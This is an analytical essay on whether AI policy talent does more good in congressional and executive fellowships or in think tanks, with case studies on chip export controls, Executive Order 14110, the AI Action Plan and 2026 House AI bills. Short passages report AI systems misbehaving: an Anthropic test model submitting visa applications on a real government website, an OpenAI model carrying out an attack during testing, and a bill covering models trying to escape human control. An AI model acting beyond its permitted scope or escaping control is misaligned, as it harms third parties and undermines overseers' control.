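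This could affect fellows regardless of their own views. An agency official who has seen Burns lose his job over his former employer may not want to host someone whose salary comes partly from Moskovitz. If so, a placement programme with several funders, including some the administration trusts, would have an advantage.

Think-tank placements have the same problem, because think tanks often have the same donors. Most of the new AI institutes that Matsakis described in 2023 had links to effective altruism, and people such as Moskovitz funded them to influence how Congress regulates AI. A think tank that depends on a few donors has a strong reason to keep working on what interests those donors. The Senate's ethics rules at least limit fellows' work on their sponsor's interests, but no similar rule applies to think-tank researchers.

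One advantage of think tanks is that their reports carry the institute's name, so readers can often look up its donors and judge the argument accordingly. A fellow's memo usually stays inside the office, and the public sees only the senator's bill. But the senator has to approve the bill and answer to voters for it, while a donor who likes a think tank's report may pay for another one. Outside funding is therefore a good reason for stricter disclosure in Congress, but not for preferring think tanks.

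### When each kind of placement comes out ahead

None of the premises holds everywhere, so the better placement depends on the circumstances, and party control is one of the most important. From January 2027, an engineer who is happy to work for Democrats could have a lot of influence on a committee, while one who supports Trump's agenda might do better in the executive branch. A Republican who wants to work on legislation has a harder choice. Republican senators will still matter, because Democrats need some of their votes, but a right-leaning think tank with ties to the administration might offer more influence than a House minority office.

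In late 2026 it was still unclear which committees would lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, hadn't ruled out a select panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' authority. Horizon's next fellows won't choose their host offices until April and May 2027, by which time they should know which committees have authority over AI and can avoid joining one that has just lost it.

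People already in government have an advantage when a policy window opens. In late 2026, new scrutiny of Nvidia's chip sales to China led lawmakers to revise language from four export-control bills for the annual defence bill. An aide on the right committee could suggest a better definition that week, but a researcher who had just started a paper would finish too late. Between windows, a researcher can prepare proposals for the next one, while an aide may have nothing to advance.

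There are signs that AI legislation will still have a chance of passing in 2027. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. This makes congressional placements more attractive than in an ordinary year.

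Government placements also have an advantage when proposals are already well developed. Incident reporting is already in Moran's bill and California's law, and it has several supporters outside Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has also been expanding the incident-reporting rules in a separate AI bill, the FRONTIER Act. Another paper arguing for the idea would add little, but someone in government could still fix a definition or win a vote the bill still needs.

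Trahan's draft also includes audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Somebody still has to decide how to measure an AI system's contribution to research, what a company should let auditors see, and which results should cause concern. A think-tank researcher with six months to answer those questions could be more useful than another aide in an office that needs the answers.

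Seniority has a less predictable effect. Someone with little experience may have no choice, since Horizon's junior fellows can go only to think tanks. A mid-career engineer whom nobody in Washington knows gains the most from a government job, because people return a Senate committee's calls even if they've never heard of the caller. A well-known expert needs that help less and can have several offices asking for advice, as Hammond does. But a senior government post with authority may have more impact than a think-tank job, if the expert can keep it for more than a few months.

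Personal fit can easily outweigh all of this. Some people would be miserable writing a speech for a policy they dislike, and others would get nothing done in six months without a deadline. In the worked example, the staffer makes the better outcome 2 percentage points more likely. If a poor fit reduced that to 1.9 points, the staffer's advantage over a replacement would fall by a fifth, and the researcher would have just as much impact.

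## What it means for the two kinds of placement to be complementary

Government and think-tank placements are complements if an extra placement of one kind does more good when there are more of the other kind, and substitutes if it does less.

The definition comes from economics. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, used it to explain why companies outside Japan often failed when they copied one Japanese business practice at a time. The practices worked well in Japan partly because companies there used them together. Economists have since applied the idea widely to organisations, which is the subject of Brynjolfsson and Milgrom's (2012) handbook chapter, *Complementarity in Organizations*.

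### The four situations to compare

To find out whether two placements are complements, we have to compare four situations: neither placement exists, only the government one does (inside only), only the think-tank one does (outside only), or both do. If I stands for the impact in each situation, the placements are complements when

I(both) − I(inside only) > I(outside only) − I(neither)

The left side is what the researcher adds when a fellow is already in government. The right side is what the researcher adds without a fellow there. The placements are substitutes if the left side is smaller, and independent if the two sides are equal. The numbers below are invented.

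| | Complements | Independent | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inside only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Outside only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 6 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Researcher adds, with a fellow in place | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fellow adds, with a researcher in place | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |

In the complements column, having a fellow in place raises the researcher's contribution from 1 to 4, and having a researcher in place raises the fellow's from 2 to 5. Both increases are 3, and they always match because complementarity is symmetric, as Milgrom and Roberts point out. Think tanks that make government fellows more effective therefore become more effective themselves, although the senator's office may well get all the credit.

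Substitutes can still be worth having together. In the last column, adding the researcher raises the total from 2 to 2.5, though the researcher would have added more alone.

The two placements can also be so complementary that neither is worth funding without the other. A researcher's proposal might go unread, while a fellow without a proposal might persuade a senator to introduce a badly drafted bill. Together they might produce a good law. A funder who paid for only a researcher one year and only a fellow the next would conclude that neither placement works.

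Whether the two kinds of placement are complementary may depend on how many there already are. The first think-tank researcher working on incident reporting could make a Senate fellow much more effective, but a tenth would help much less and would mostly add to the fellow's reading.

### Three claims that are easier to support

Evidence that both kinds of placement are useful is easy to find, but it doesn't show that they are complementary, because both are useful in all three columns of the table. For example, CSET researchers and government officials both worked on chip export controls, and each could have contributed exactly as much without the other.

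People also move between the two. Remco Zwetsloot worked at CSET before he founded Horizon, and Lars Erik Schonander went from a think tank to a Senate committee. Schonander told Roll Call that his year on the committee helped him think about the "pain points" of members and their staff. That would make him a better think-tank researcher if he went back, so a person's first placement can raise the value of their second. But it doesn't follow that a fellow in the Senate this year makes somebody else's think-tank research more effective.

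Finally, the two kinds of placement often appear together, partly because the same foundation paid for both. Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder and Horizon's first funder, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. A senator who already cares about AI is also more likely to accept a fellow and to invite researchers in for briefings. That office might then get a lot done on AI even if the fellow and the researchers never helped each other.

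Economists who study companies have the same problem. *Athey on Organizational Complementarities* (Klein, 2007) explains that when practices occur in clusters, it is hard to estimate what each one adds. According to *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998), a valid test needs something that affects which practices a company adopts but is unrelated to how well they would work there. For placements, a lottery that decided which offices got a fellow would meet this requirement.

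### How each kind could make the other more effective

The first mechanism is absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge produced outside it. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) introduced the term for companies. It argued that this ability depends largely on what a company's people already know, and cited research showing that companies that do their own research are better at using other people's. A fellow who used to work at an AI company would probably notice a gap in a paper's definition of an incident that someone who has never trained an AI model might miss, and could ask the researcher to fix it.

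Cohen and Levinthal call such a person a gatekeeper, someone who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues. They also warn that a few gatekeepers may not be enough, because the colleagues need some background too. If the legislative director doesn't understand the fellow's explanation, the paper still goes unused. They think it's better to have many people in touch with the outside when a technology is changing quickly and nobody knows where in the organisation a new finding will be useful. AI fits that description well, which suggests that one AI fellow can't do this job for a whole committee. An ordinary aide with some training in AI might make the fellow more useful.

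Knowing whom to ask is also part of absorptive capacity. A fellow who knows which of five institutes has the best chip analyst can get a good answer in an afternoon. *The Extroverted Firm*, a study of companies, makes the related prediction that computers and decentralised decision-making help companies more if they keep track of customers and competitors. Both theories are about business, though, and a company has fewer reasons than a senator to turn down a good idea. A senator who understands a proposal perfectly may still reject it for political reasons.

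The second mechanism is having a proposal ready when a policy window opens. The standard account is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the political scientist John Kingdon, which describes three mostly separate streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop and criticise, and politics, including elections and changes in the public mood. A window opens when a crisis or a political change lets someone attach a proposal to a problem that politicians now want to solve, and it usually closes quickly.

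Think-tank researchers mostly work in the second stream, while a government fellow sees the first and third from close up. Suppose the chance that a good proposal is ready when the window opens is 20%, and a researcher raises it to 60%. Suppose also that the chance of an office taking up a proposal that is ready is 10%, and a fellow raises it to 30%. A law needs both steps, so the chances multiply:

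| | No researcher | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| No fellow | 2% | 6% |
| Fellow | 6% | 18% |

The researcher adds 4 percentage points without the fellow and 12 with the fellow. People's work is always complementary in this way when all the steps must succeed and each person improves a different one. But the result depends on how good the existing staff and researchers are. If the office already had an aide who was certain to take up any good proposal, the fellow would add nothing, whether or not the researcher had written one.

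Third, a contact in government can make think-tank research more timely. A fellow who can't share a draft can often still tell a researcher that the committee is interested in incident reporting and will want to know how much it would cost small companies. The researcher can then answer that question within the month instead of publishing a general paper in the spring, and the fellow gets an analysis nobody in the office had time to do.

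The fourth mechanism works over years. Think tanks employ officials whose party has lost power, and many return to government when their party does. Early in the Obama administration, more than 60% of the assistant secretaries at the State Department had come from think tanks. If a think tank hires a Republican aide who loses a committee job in January 2027, the aide keeps using what they learned about AI in policy work, so the original government placement has a longer effect. If no think tank hires the aide, they may go to a technology company and never return to policy.

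All four mechanisms also need a decision-maker who is willing to act. A fellow and a researcher might be strong complements in the office of a committee chair who wants an AI bill, but make no difference to each other's work in the office of a senator who doesn't. Whether two things are complements often depends on other parts of the system in this way. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on companies, recommends studying many parts of an organisation together, because a few selected ones don't represent the whole system.

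### How one kind could replace the other

If a fellow and a researcher would do the same job, having both is partly a waste. Suppose a senator needs to know whether a clause covers unreleased models, and the fellow and the researcher each have a 50% chance of noticing that it doesn't. If both check independently, the chance that at least one notices is 75%, so the second person adds 25 percentage points, half of what they would have added alone.

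Kao and Ji found that aides in the same House office were close substitutes, perhaps for a similar reason. So a researcher who mainly briefs congressional offices is more likely to substitute for a fellow than one who spends months developing a new proposal.

Travis Moore, TechCongress's founder, told Roll Call that expertise "needs to live in-house". If he's right, outside briefings are a poor substitute for a fellow. That seems plausible for urgent questions and confidential drafts, but less plausible for questions that can wait two weeks. Nobody seems to have measured how often offices use outside briefings instead of hiring an expert.

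In-house experts can also make an office less interested in outside advice. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a group whose members share specialised knowledge may reject outside ideas, which they call the "not-invented-here" syndrome. They cite Katz and Allen, who found that project groups communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had worked together. A single fellow who stays for a year is unlikely to cause this problem, but a permanent AI team might.

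Government offices and think tanks may also compete for the same people. This limits which situations are possible, but it isn't strictly substitution, because neither person becomes less effective. If only one suitable engineer is available, a funder can achieve the table's impact of 2 or 1 but not 6, however strong the complementarity. Milgrom and Roberts treat such limits separately from the effects of the activities.

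The two kinds of placement compete more for some kinds of people than for others. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that fellowship programmes were too small for all the candidates and hosts who wanted to take part, so there may be enough people for more placements of both kinds. But Samuel Hammond's comment that technical talent is scarce, especially on the right, suggests that a Republican office and a conservative think tank could easily want the same engineer. In that case, training another conservative engineer would help more than creating another post.

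### Which cities used what they had tested

No study has measured how government and think-tank placements affect each other in AI policy. The closest evidence comes from research in other settings on what happens to outside work when someone inside leaves.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities. An outside group, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, had helped city departments test new versions of letters, emails and other messages, such as bill reminders. In 27% of the trials, the city went on to use a version it had tested.

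The strength of the results made little difference to whether cities adopted a message. They adopted 30% of the messages that had a statistically significant positive effect and 25% of the rest. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities got only a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting every message that worked.

Having a contact inside the department may have helped. The adoption rate was 33% if at least one of the city employees who had worked on the trial was still there, and 19% if they had all left. But a gap this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). After adjusting for city size and whether the city was certified as "data-driven", the gap was about 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −3 to 29.

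Whether the city already sent the message mattered far more. Cities adopted 14 of the 21 changes to existing messages (67%), but only 6 of the 52 new messages (12%). DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is inertia. The city sends an existing letter anyway, so changing the wording is easy, but somebody has to decide to send a new one and find the staff to do it. When they asked city employees what would help most, the employees chose more priority from decision-makers and put stronger evidence near the bottom.

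For AI policy, this suggests that researchers should look for something the government already does and propose a change to it. A think tank might get further by proposing an extra question on an existing cybersecurity reporting form than by proposing a new reporting system. An agency fellow is more likely to know which forms exist and who can change them, so the two kinds of placement could complement each other in this way. The study didn't test this, though, and rewording a letter is much easier than imposing a new duty on AI companies.

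The study also covers only two of the four situations. The outside group took part in all 73 trials, so the study compares having both with having only the outsiders. It doesn't show what city staff would have improved without the outside group. The employees who stayed weren't a random group either, and departments that keep their staff may be better run in other ways.

If the 14-point gap is real, it is only partly good news for fellowships. The employees who helped had worked on the trial and were still there years later. A fellow who leaves after 12 months is more like the employees who had left.

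### What a contact in the Senate is worth to a lobbyist

There is stronger evidence that people outside government benefit from knowing someone inside. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied former congressional staff who had become lobbyists. When the senator a lobbyist used to work for left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for the median lobbyist in the group.

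The study used lobbying records from 1998 to 2008 to compare each lobbyist's revenue before and after the senator left. It also accounted for how other lobbyists with former bosses in the same party and chamber were doing. Revenue wasn't falling before the senator left, but it dropped in the first six months afterward and was still about 20% lower three years later. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues conclude that clients were paying for access, because the lobbyists still had their skills and their knowledge of Congress.

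The loss was larger when the senator had more power. It was 36% when the senator sat on the Finance Committee and 31% when the senator sat on Appropriations. Lobbyists who had worked for House members had no clear loss on average, but those linked to members of the powerful Ways and Means Committee lost 35%.

These results show that contacts and lobbying work are complements for earning money. A lobbyist earns more when a senator they know is in office, but knowing a senator brings no lobbying income to someone who doesn't lobby. We can't say the same about changing policy, because a senator's office gets plenty done without any particular lobbyist. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also say they have no direct evidence that clients got anything for their money, although clients presumably expected to.

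A think-tank researcher may depend less on access than a lobbyist does, because a good paper can persuade people who have never met its author. The lobbyists' contacts were also senators, who can vote on bills and block them, while a placement programme would give a researcher a contact on a senator's staff.

The study is more directly relevant to people who go from Congress to a think tank. Their knowledge of how a bill becomes law should last for years, but much of their access may disappear in one election. A think tank that relies on one former aide to reach a single senator could suddenly lose that access, so it should try to know people in several offices and both parties.

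### How a funder should divide the money

Suppose a funder can pay for two placements. The first government fellow would add 2, and a second would add 1.5 because the best office is already taken, so two fellows would achieve 3.5. One fellow and one researcher would achieve 6 if the two kinds of placement are complements, 3 if they are independent and 2.5 if they are substitutes. The funder should pay for one of each if they are complements and for two fellows otherwise.

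If the two placements were only weakly complementary, two fellows could still achieve more than one of each. For example, if one of each achieved 3.4, they would be complements, because 3.4 is more than 2 + 1, but two fellows would achieve slightly more.

If the two kinds of placement are independent, the funder should pay for the better kind until one more would add no more than a placement of the other kind. Suppose a researcher adds 1, the first fellow adds 2 and the second adds 1.5. If a third fellow would add only 1, the funder could just as well pay for a researcher, and if a fourth would add 0.5, a researcher would be the better choice. If the two kinds are substitutes, a researcher adds less than 1 once there are fellows, so the funder should usually pay for more fellows before paying for a researcher.

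Even if the two kinds of placement are strong complements, an equal split isn't necessarily best, because one researcher's proposal can serve several offices. Suppose a funder has five placements to give, each fellow goes to a different office, and one researcher can support up to four fellows. Using the numbers for complements, four fellows and one researcher would achieve 4 × 5 + 1, or 21. Three fellows and two researchers would achieve only 17, because the second researcher has nobody left to help and adds only 1. Five fellows with no researcher would achieve 10.

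A funder also has to count the people others already fund. If a subject already has enough good researchers, strong complementarity is a reason to spend everything on government fellows, who can use the research. If there are fellows in the right offices but no workable proposals, the money should go to think tanks.

Funders should also respond differently to changing circumstances depending on which theory they believe. If the new Congress is keen on AI legislation in 2027, placements there will become more valuable. A funder who thinks the two kinds are complements should then pay for more think-tank researchers as well, because the extra fellows will need proposals, while one who thinks they are substitutes should move money from think tanks to congressional placements.

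When neither placement is worth much alone, two funders deciding separately may both refuse to pay. They would do better to agree on a subject and fund both kinds of placement in it. But the Senate's ethics rules limit how closely they can coordinate. A foundation that paid a researcher to promote a bill and a fellow to work on it in a senator's office would risk breaking those rules. It would be much safer to introduce fellows to researchers from several institutes and let them decide whether to work together.

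## Four US AI policy decisions and the people who worked on them

To see what placements might achieve, we can take a real decision and ask who proposed it, who drafted it, and what would probably have happened without them. The answers are often incomplete because official documents name the people who approved a policy but rarely those who wrote it. Most of the people we can name were also more senior than a typical fellow, so their influence is a better guide to what government offices and think tanks can do than to what one extra fellow would add.

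### Controls on AI chip exports to China

In October 2022, the Department of Commerce began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. It planned to refuse most applications. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, and staff at the National Security Council helped shape it.

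CSET, the Georgetown think tank, had been studying the subject for about three years by then. In 2020, its researchers Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that democracies should keep China dependent on them for advanced chips, mainly by restricting sales of the equipment needed to make them. Another CSET report, *Silicon Twist*, came out four months before the rule and found that American companies had designed nearly all the AI chips it could identify in Chinese military purchasing records.

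Several people from CSET had taken jobs in the White House by the time officials were writing the rule. Jason Matheny, the centre's founding director, joined in 2021 and oversaw policy on technology and national security, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Khan and Tarun Chhabra joined the National Security Council's staff, and Ben Buchanan went to the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Matheny left to run RAND in July 2022, three months before Commerce issued the rule, so others must have finished the work.

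Without CSET, the government would probably still have tightened its controls. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many chips and persuaded the Netherlands to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended stricter controls on chipmaking equipment. Matheny was one of its commissioners, so its advice wasn't fully independent of CSET's. CSET's research more likely affected the timing and scope of the controls than whether there were any.

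The rule depended more on the officials than on CSET's papers. Nobody outside government could have issued it, and the papers might have gone unused for years if the White House had been less worried about China. But Chhabra and Khan's own impact depends on who would otherwise have had their jobs. National security adviser Jake Sullivan wanted the United States to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, so he would probably have hired others who agreed with him, though they might have known less about the technology.

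That knowledge mattered because small details had large effects. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was selling China the A800, which was much like its restricted A100 chip but exchanged data slowly enough to stay under the second limit. Commerce closed this gap a year later. An engineer who persuaded the department to drop the second limit in 2022 would have kept many powerful chips out of China, whether they worked at Commerce or sent in a comment from a think tank.

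The licence requirement still exists, but the government now uses it very differently. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which has more than three times the processing power that the 2022 rule allowed without a licence. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None of these chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

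The people who designed the controls created a power that lasted, but a later administration decided how to use it. Some recent changes have instead tightened the controls. On 16 November 2026, Commerce issued an interim rule to stop Chinese AI developers from getting around them by renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Congress may go further in the annual defence bill. The latest version of one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

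The figures on approved chips come from licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released in November. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists one 2026 fellow on that committee's majority staff, working on export controls and semiconductors, and another on the House's China committee, working on similar subjects. Either could have helped obtain the records or draft the new language. The public record doesn't mention them, so we can't tell whether they did.

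### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks on AI. The most important one for frontier AI was for the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies that trained very large models. A company had to report if it used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological data. It also had to describe how it protected the model from theft and share the results of its safety tests. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence.

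White House staff ran the drafting, and Buchanan was one of the main people involved. That December, Politico reported that RAND had also played a key part, especially in the reporting requirements. It cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an AI researcher who knew about the drafting. RAND said government agencies had asked it for analysis of catastrophic risks from AI. Both accounts could be true, since an agency can ask for analysis and then copy parts of it into an order. But the drafts aren't public, so outsiders can't check which words came from RAND.

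Matheny had worked at the White House until the summer of 2022, and his RAND colleague Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist, had worked there with him. They knew how officials draft an executive order and which offices have to agree to it. Someone who had spent those years at a think tank might have had equally good ideas about AI but sent them to the wrong person.

Alstott had also been promoting a stronger policy. In April 2023, he emailed a detailed proposal for AI licensing to several members of a network of policy groups and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, according to Politico's earlier investigation. He said the proposal wasn't a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because it wasn't final. In September, he testified to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks from AI. Senator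 Mitt Romney said afterwards that the testimony had underscored his fear of AI.

The same expert had contacts in dozens of offices, but Congress didn't pass the licensing law he proposed. His think tank reportedly succeeded with a weaker measure that the president could impose without Congress. The difference probably had more to do with whose approval was needed than with the quality of the work.

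The White House would almost certainly have issued an executive order on AI without RAND. It had already persuaded seven AI companies to make voluntary safety commitments in July 2023 and wanted to go further. The order might well have required some reporting too, perhaps with a different threshold or less attention to biological models. If Politico's report is right, RAND contributed a large share of the details in one section of a long order. Without White House staff who wanted that section, RAND's text would have failed, as Alstott's licensing proposal did.

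President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. It had lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring companies to report regularly but had not finalized it.

Parts of the order did last. California's SB 53 uses the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Commerce set up its AI testing centre partly to carry out the order, and the centre still exists, although the Trump administration renamed it.

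The Trump administration has also returned to some of the same ideas. In June 2026, it issued an executive order asking for early access to AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It went further in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. Hoefer's (2026) *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* reports that the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called effective altruism dangerous, in charge of designing the process.

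Michael is unlikely to have taken the idea from RAND. His involvement suggests that alarming incidents would eventually have led some administration to ask for reports, whoever had worked on the 2023 order. If so, the people behind the order mainly got companies to start reporting earlier, and the revocation undid much of that.

### The AI Action Plan

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump told his advisers to produce an AI action plan within 180 days. The White House published the plan in July 2025, with more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies. It aimed to speed up AI development by removing regulations, building data centres and promoting exports of American technology. It also recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks and fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

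Dean Ball had been a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University, and wrote a popular newsletter on AI policy. He joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser in April 2025. He left in August, a few weeks after the plan came out, and became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, where Samuel Hammond works. He was in government for about four months, less time than the shortest Horizon fellowship.

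Ball has described himself as the plan's main staff drafter. The published plan has the names of three senior officials on it, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, but not his. His description is plausible, because someone at his level normally writes the first draft of such a document. But it is his own account, and we can't tell from it which recommendations he added, which his bosses required, and which other agencies insisted on.

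The plan would have existed without Ball. Trump had ordered it, chosen its general direction and set the deadline before Ball arrived, and the office had already collected more than 10,000 public comments. Ball's impact must therefore have been on its contents. A drafter who cared less about AI safety might have left out the research on controlling AI systems, or reduced it to a sentence. The plan's 90 recommendations had to be written in three months, so senior officials can't have thought hard about every one, and the drafter probably had a fair amount of freedom on the less political ones.

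One of Ball's ideas shows the limits of that freedom. In April 2025, he published a proposal for government-licensed private organisations to oversee AI developers, who would get protection from some lawsuits in return. The plan contains nothing like this, even though Ball was its main drafter and this was his most developed proposal. He may have decided not to suggest it, or his superiors may have rejected it.

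The think tank contributed less directly. Mercatus gave Ball time to write about AI policy, and his writing made him someone the new administration might want to hire. Without that work, he would probably have been one of the 10,000 people who sent in comments. If he hadn't gone into government, the same writing would have had much less effect on the plan.

The plan's recommendations depend on agencies to carry them out, since the plan isn't a law. Some still have support. The plan suggested exploring ways to check where exported chips end up, which is the subject of the Chip Security Act, one of four bills that lawmakers are trying to attach to the defence bill. In November 2026, Nvidia also said it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips, but it was under pressure over smuggling allegations by then, and these probably influenced the decision more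 than the plan did.

Other parts of the plan are now out of date. In the spring of 2026, the White House was still telling Congress not to create a new regulator for AI. By early June, it had begun what Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls a pivot toward overseeing the most powerful models. An evaluation of the plan on its first anniversary would have reached a rather different conclusion from one done in late 2025.

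### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Nathaniel Moran's House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is the closest thing in Congress to the incident-reporting proposal that the fellow and the researcher in earlier examples were working on. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models and developers pose a serious enough risk to be covered. A covered developer would have to report an incident within seven days of learning about it. Incidents would include a model trying to escape human control, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

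Commerce could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it broke the rules. In exchange, no government could use a company's reports to regulate it or take it to court, except to enforce the reporting law. The near-miss clause and this protection are both details that take careful thought, and aviation safety has long used similar ones.

The bill doesn't name that person. Moran is its only sponsor. The copy on his website has a time stamp of 3:29 p.m. on 23 June 2026, two days before he introduced the bill, and a file name based on his surname. The time stamp and file name are typical of text from the House's legislative lawyers, but they don't show who instructed those lawyers.

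Two advocacy groups supported the bill from the start. Moran's press release, which the Gladewater Mirror reprinted as *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, quotes the heads of the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network. The release doesn't show whether each group suggested the idea, commented on a draft or only provided a quote.

Fellows don't appear in the record either. TechCongress placed nobody in Moran's office in 2026, and the AI fellow he is hiring with his own budget won't start until the new Congress. Another programme might have placed a fellow there. If none did, the bill shows that a House office can produce a detailed proposal on frontier AI without a dedicated expert, perhaps with a lot of outside help.

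An expert could still improve the text. Irwin's claim that only this bill would have forced OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack seems too strong. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day Moran introduced it, Commerce would have had until late December to decide which companies it covered, but the attack happened in July.

The bill's second problem is that it exempts some behaviour that a test deliberately provokes in a model that isn't in use. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI said the attack took place during an internal test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. Another clause, on dangerous hacking abilities, would probably have covered it anyway. But the AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran and Democrat Ted Lieu introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, applies only to systems that a company offers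 to others and to incidents outside structured testing, so it looks as if the bill would have missed the attack that drew attention to it. A fellow in either office could point this out in an afternoon, and so could a think-tank researcher who read the bill.

Moran's bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, of which he isn't a member, and had made no visible progress by December. Its ideas may do better. In October, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer floated a bill that combined parts of Moran's two proposals, and Moran told Irwin that he was looking at it. By the time they released an outline on 19 November, Republican Celeste Maloy had joined them (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If some version passes in 2027, whoever first drafted Moran's definitions may have had a real impact, though nobody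 will be able to trace it.

### The Great American AI Act

The other main proposal, the Great American AI Act, was much bigger. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would have required the largest AI developers to report safety incidents and pay for independent audits twice a year. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use AI.

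We know more about where this draft's ideas came from than about who wrote it. California and New York laws, and a bill that the Illinois legislature had just passed, already covered transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Zweifel-Keegan says Illinois was also the model for the draft's independent audits. The draft would have given the federal testing centre a permanent legal basis and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its current budget. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* traces the permanent status to recommendations from a House task force on AI that Obernolte led in the previous Congress.

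The nonprofit Fathom (2026) says it "developed and championed" the independent verification model behind the audit system, in which the government licenses competing private organisations to check AI companies. Fathom has promoted the idea, but it wasn't the first to propose something like it. The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, argued for licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* in 2019, and Ball's proposal of April 2025 is similar. Several outside groups had worked on the idea for years before Congress took it up.

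The official announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), calls the draft a collaboration between the two members and names no staff or outside groups. Zweifel-Keegan reports, without confirming them, rumours that the White House had helped Obernolte choose his priorities. Trahan told Hendrix, in an interview published in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), that she and Obernolte hadn't started their negotiations with the limits on state laws, and that she had insisted throughout on letting states regulate how people use AI.

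TechCongress had one fellow in Trahan's office in 2026, working on consumer protection with a focus on privacy, and none in Obernolte's. The fellow might have helped with the clauses that protect state privacy laws, but there is no published evidence of this. Obernolte is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, so an engineer on a fellowship might have added less to his understanding of the technology than to almost any other member's, although he would have known exactly what to ask them.

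Business groups such as the Business Software Alliance supported the draft. Unions and several nonprofits opposed its limits on state laws, and one of those nonprofits, Americans for Responsible Innovation, otherwise wants stronger rules on AI. Outside groups like these can have an impact by blocking part of a bill. In November, Trahan published a revised outline that proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal one, which is closer to what the critics wanted. But Democrats had just won the House, so she had good reason to ask for more even without the critics.

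The draft was too broad to move as a single bill because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in July the House Science Committee approved 11 bills containing most of the package. The article also gives 11 as the total number of bills, which can't be right if the safety rules went to another committee. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

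The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where he hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could get a vote in December. In September, he, Trahan and eight other members asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). The House was about to recess until after the elections.

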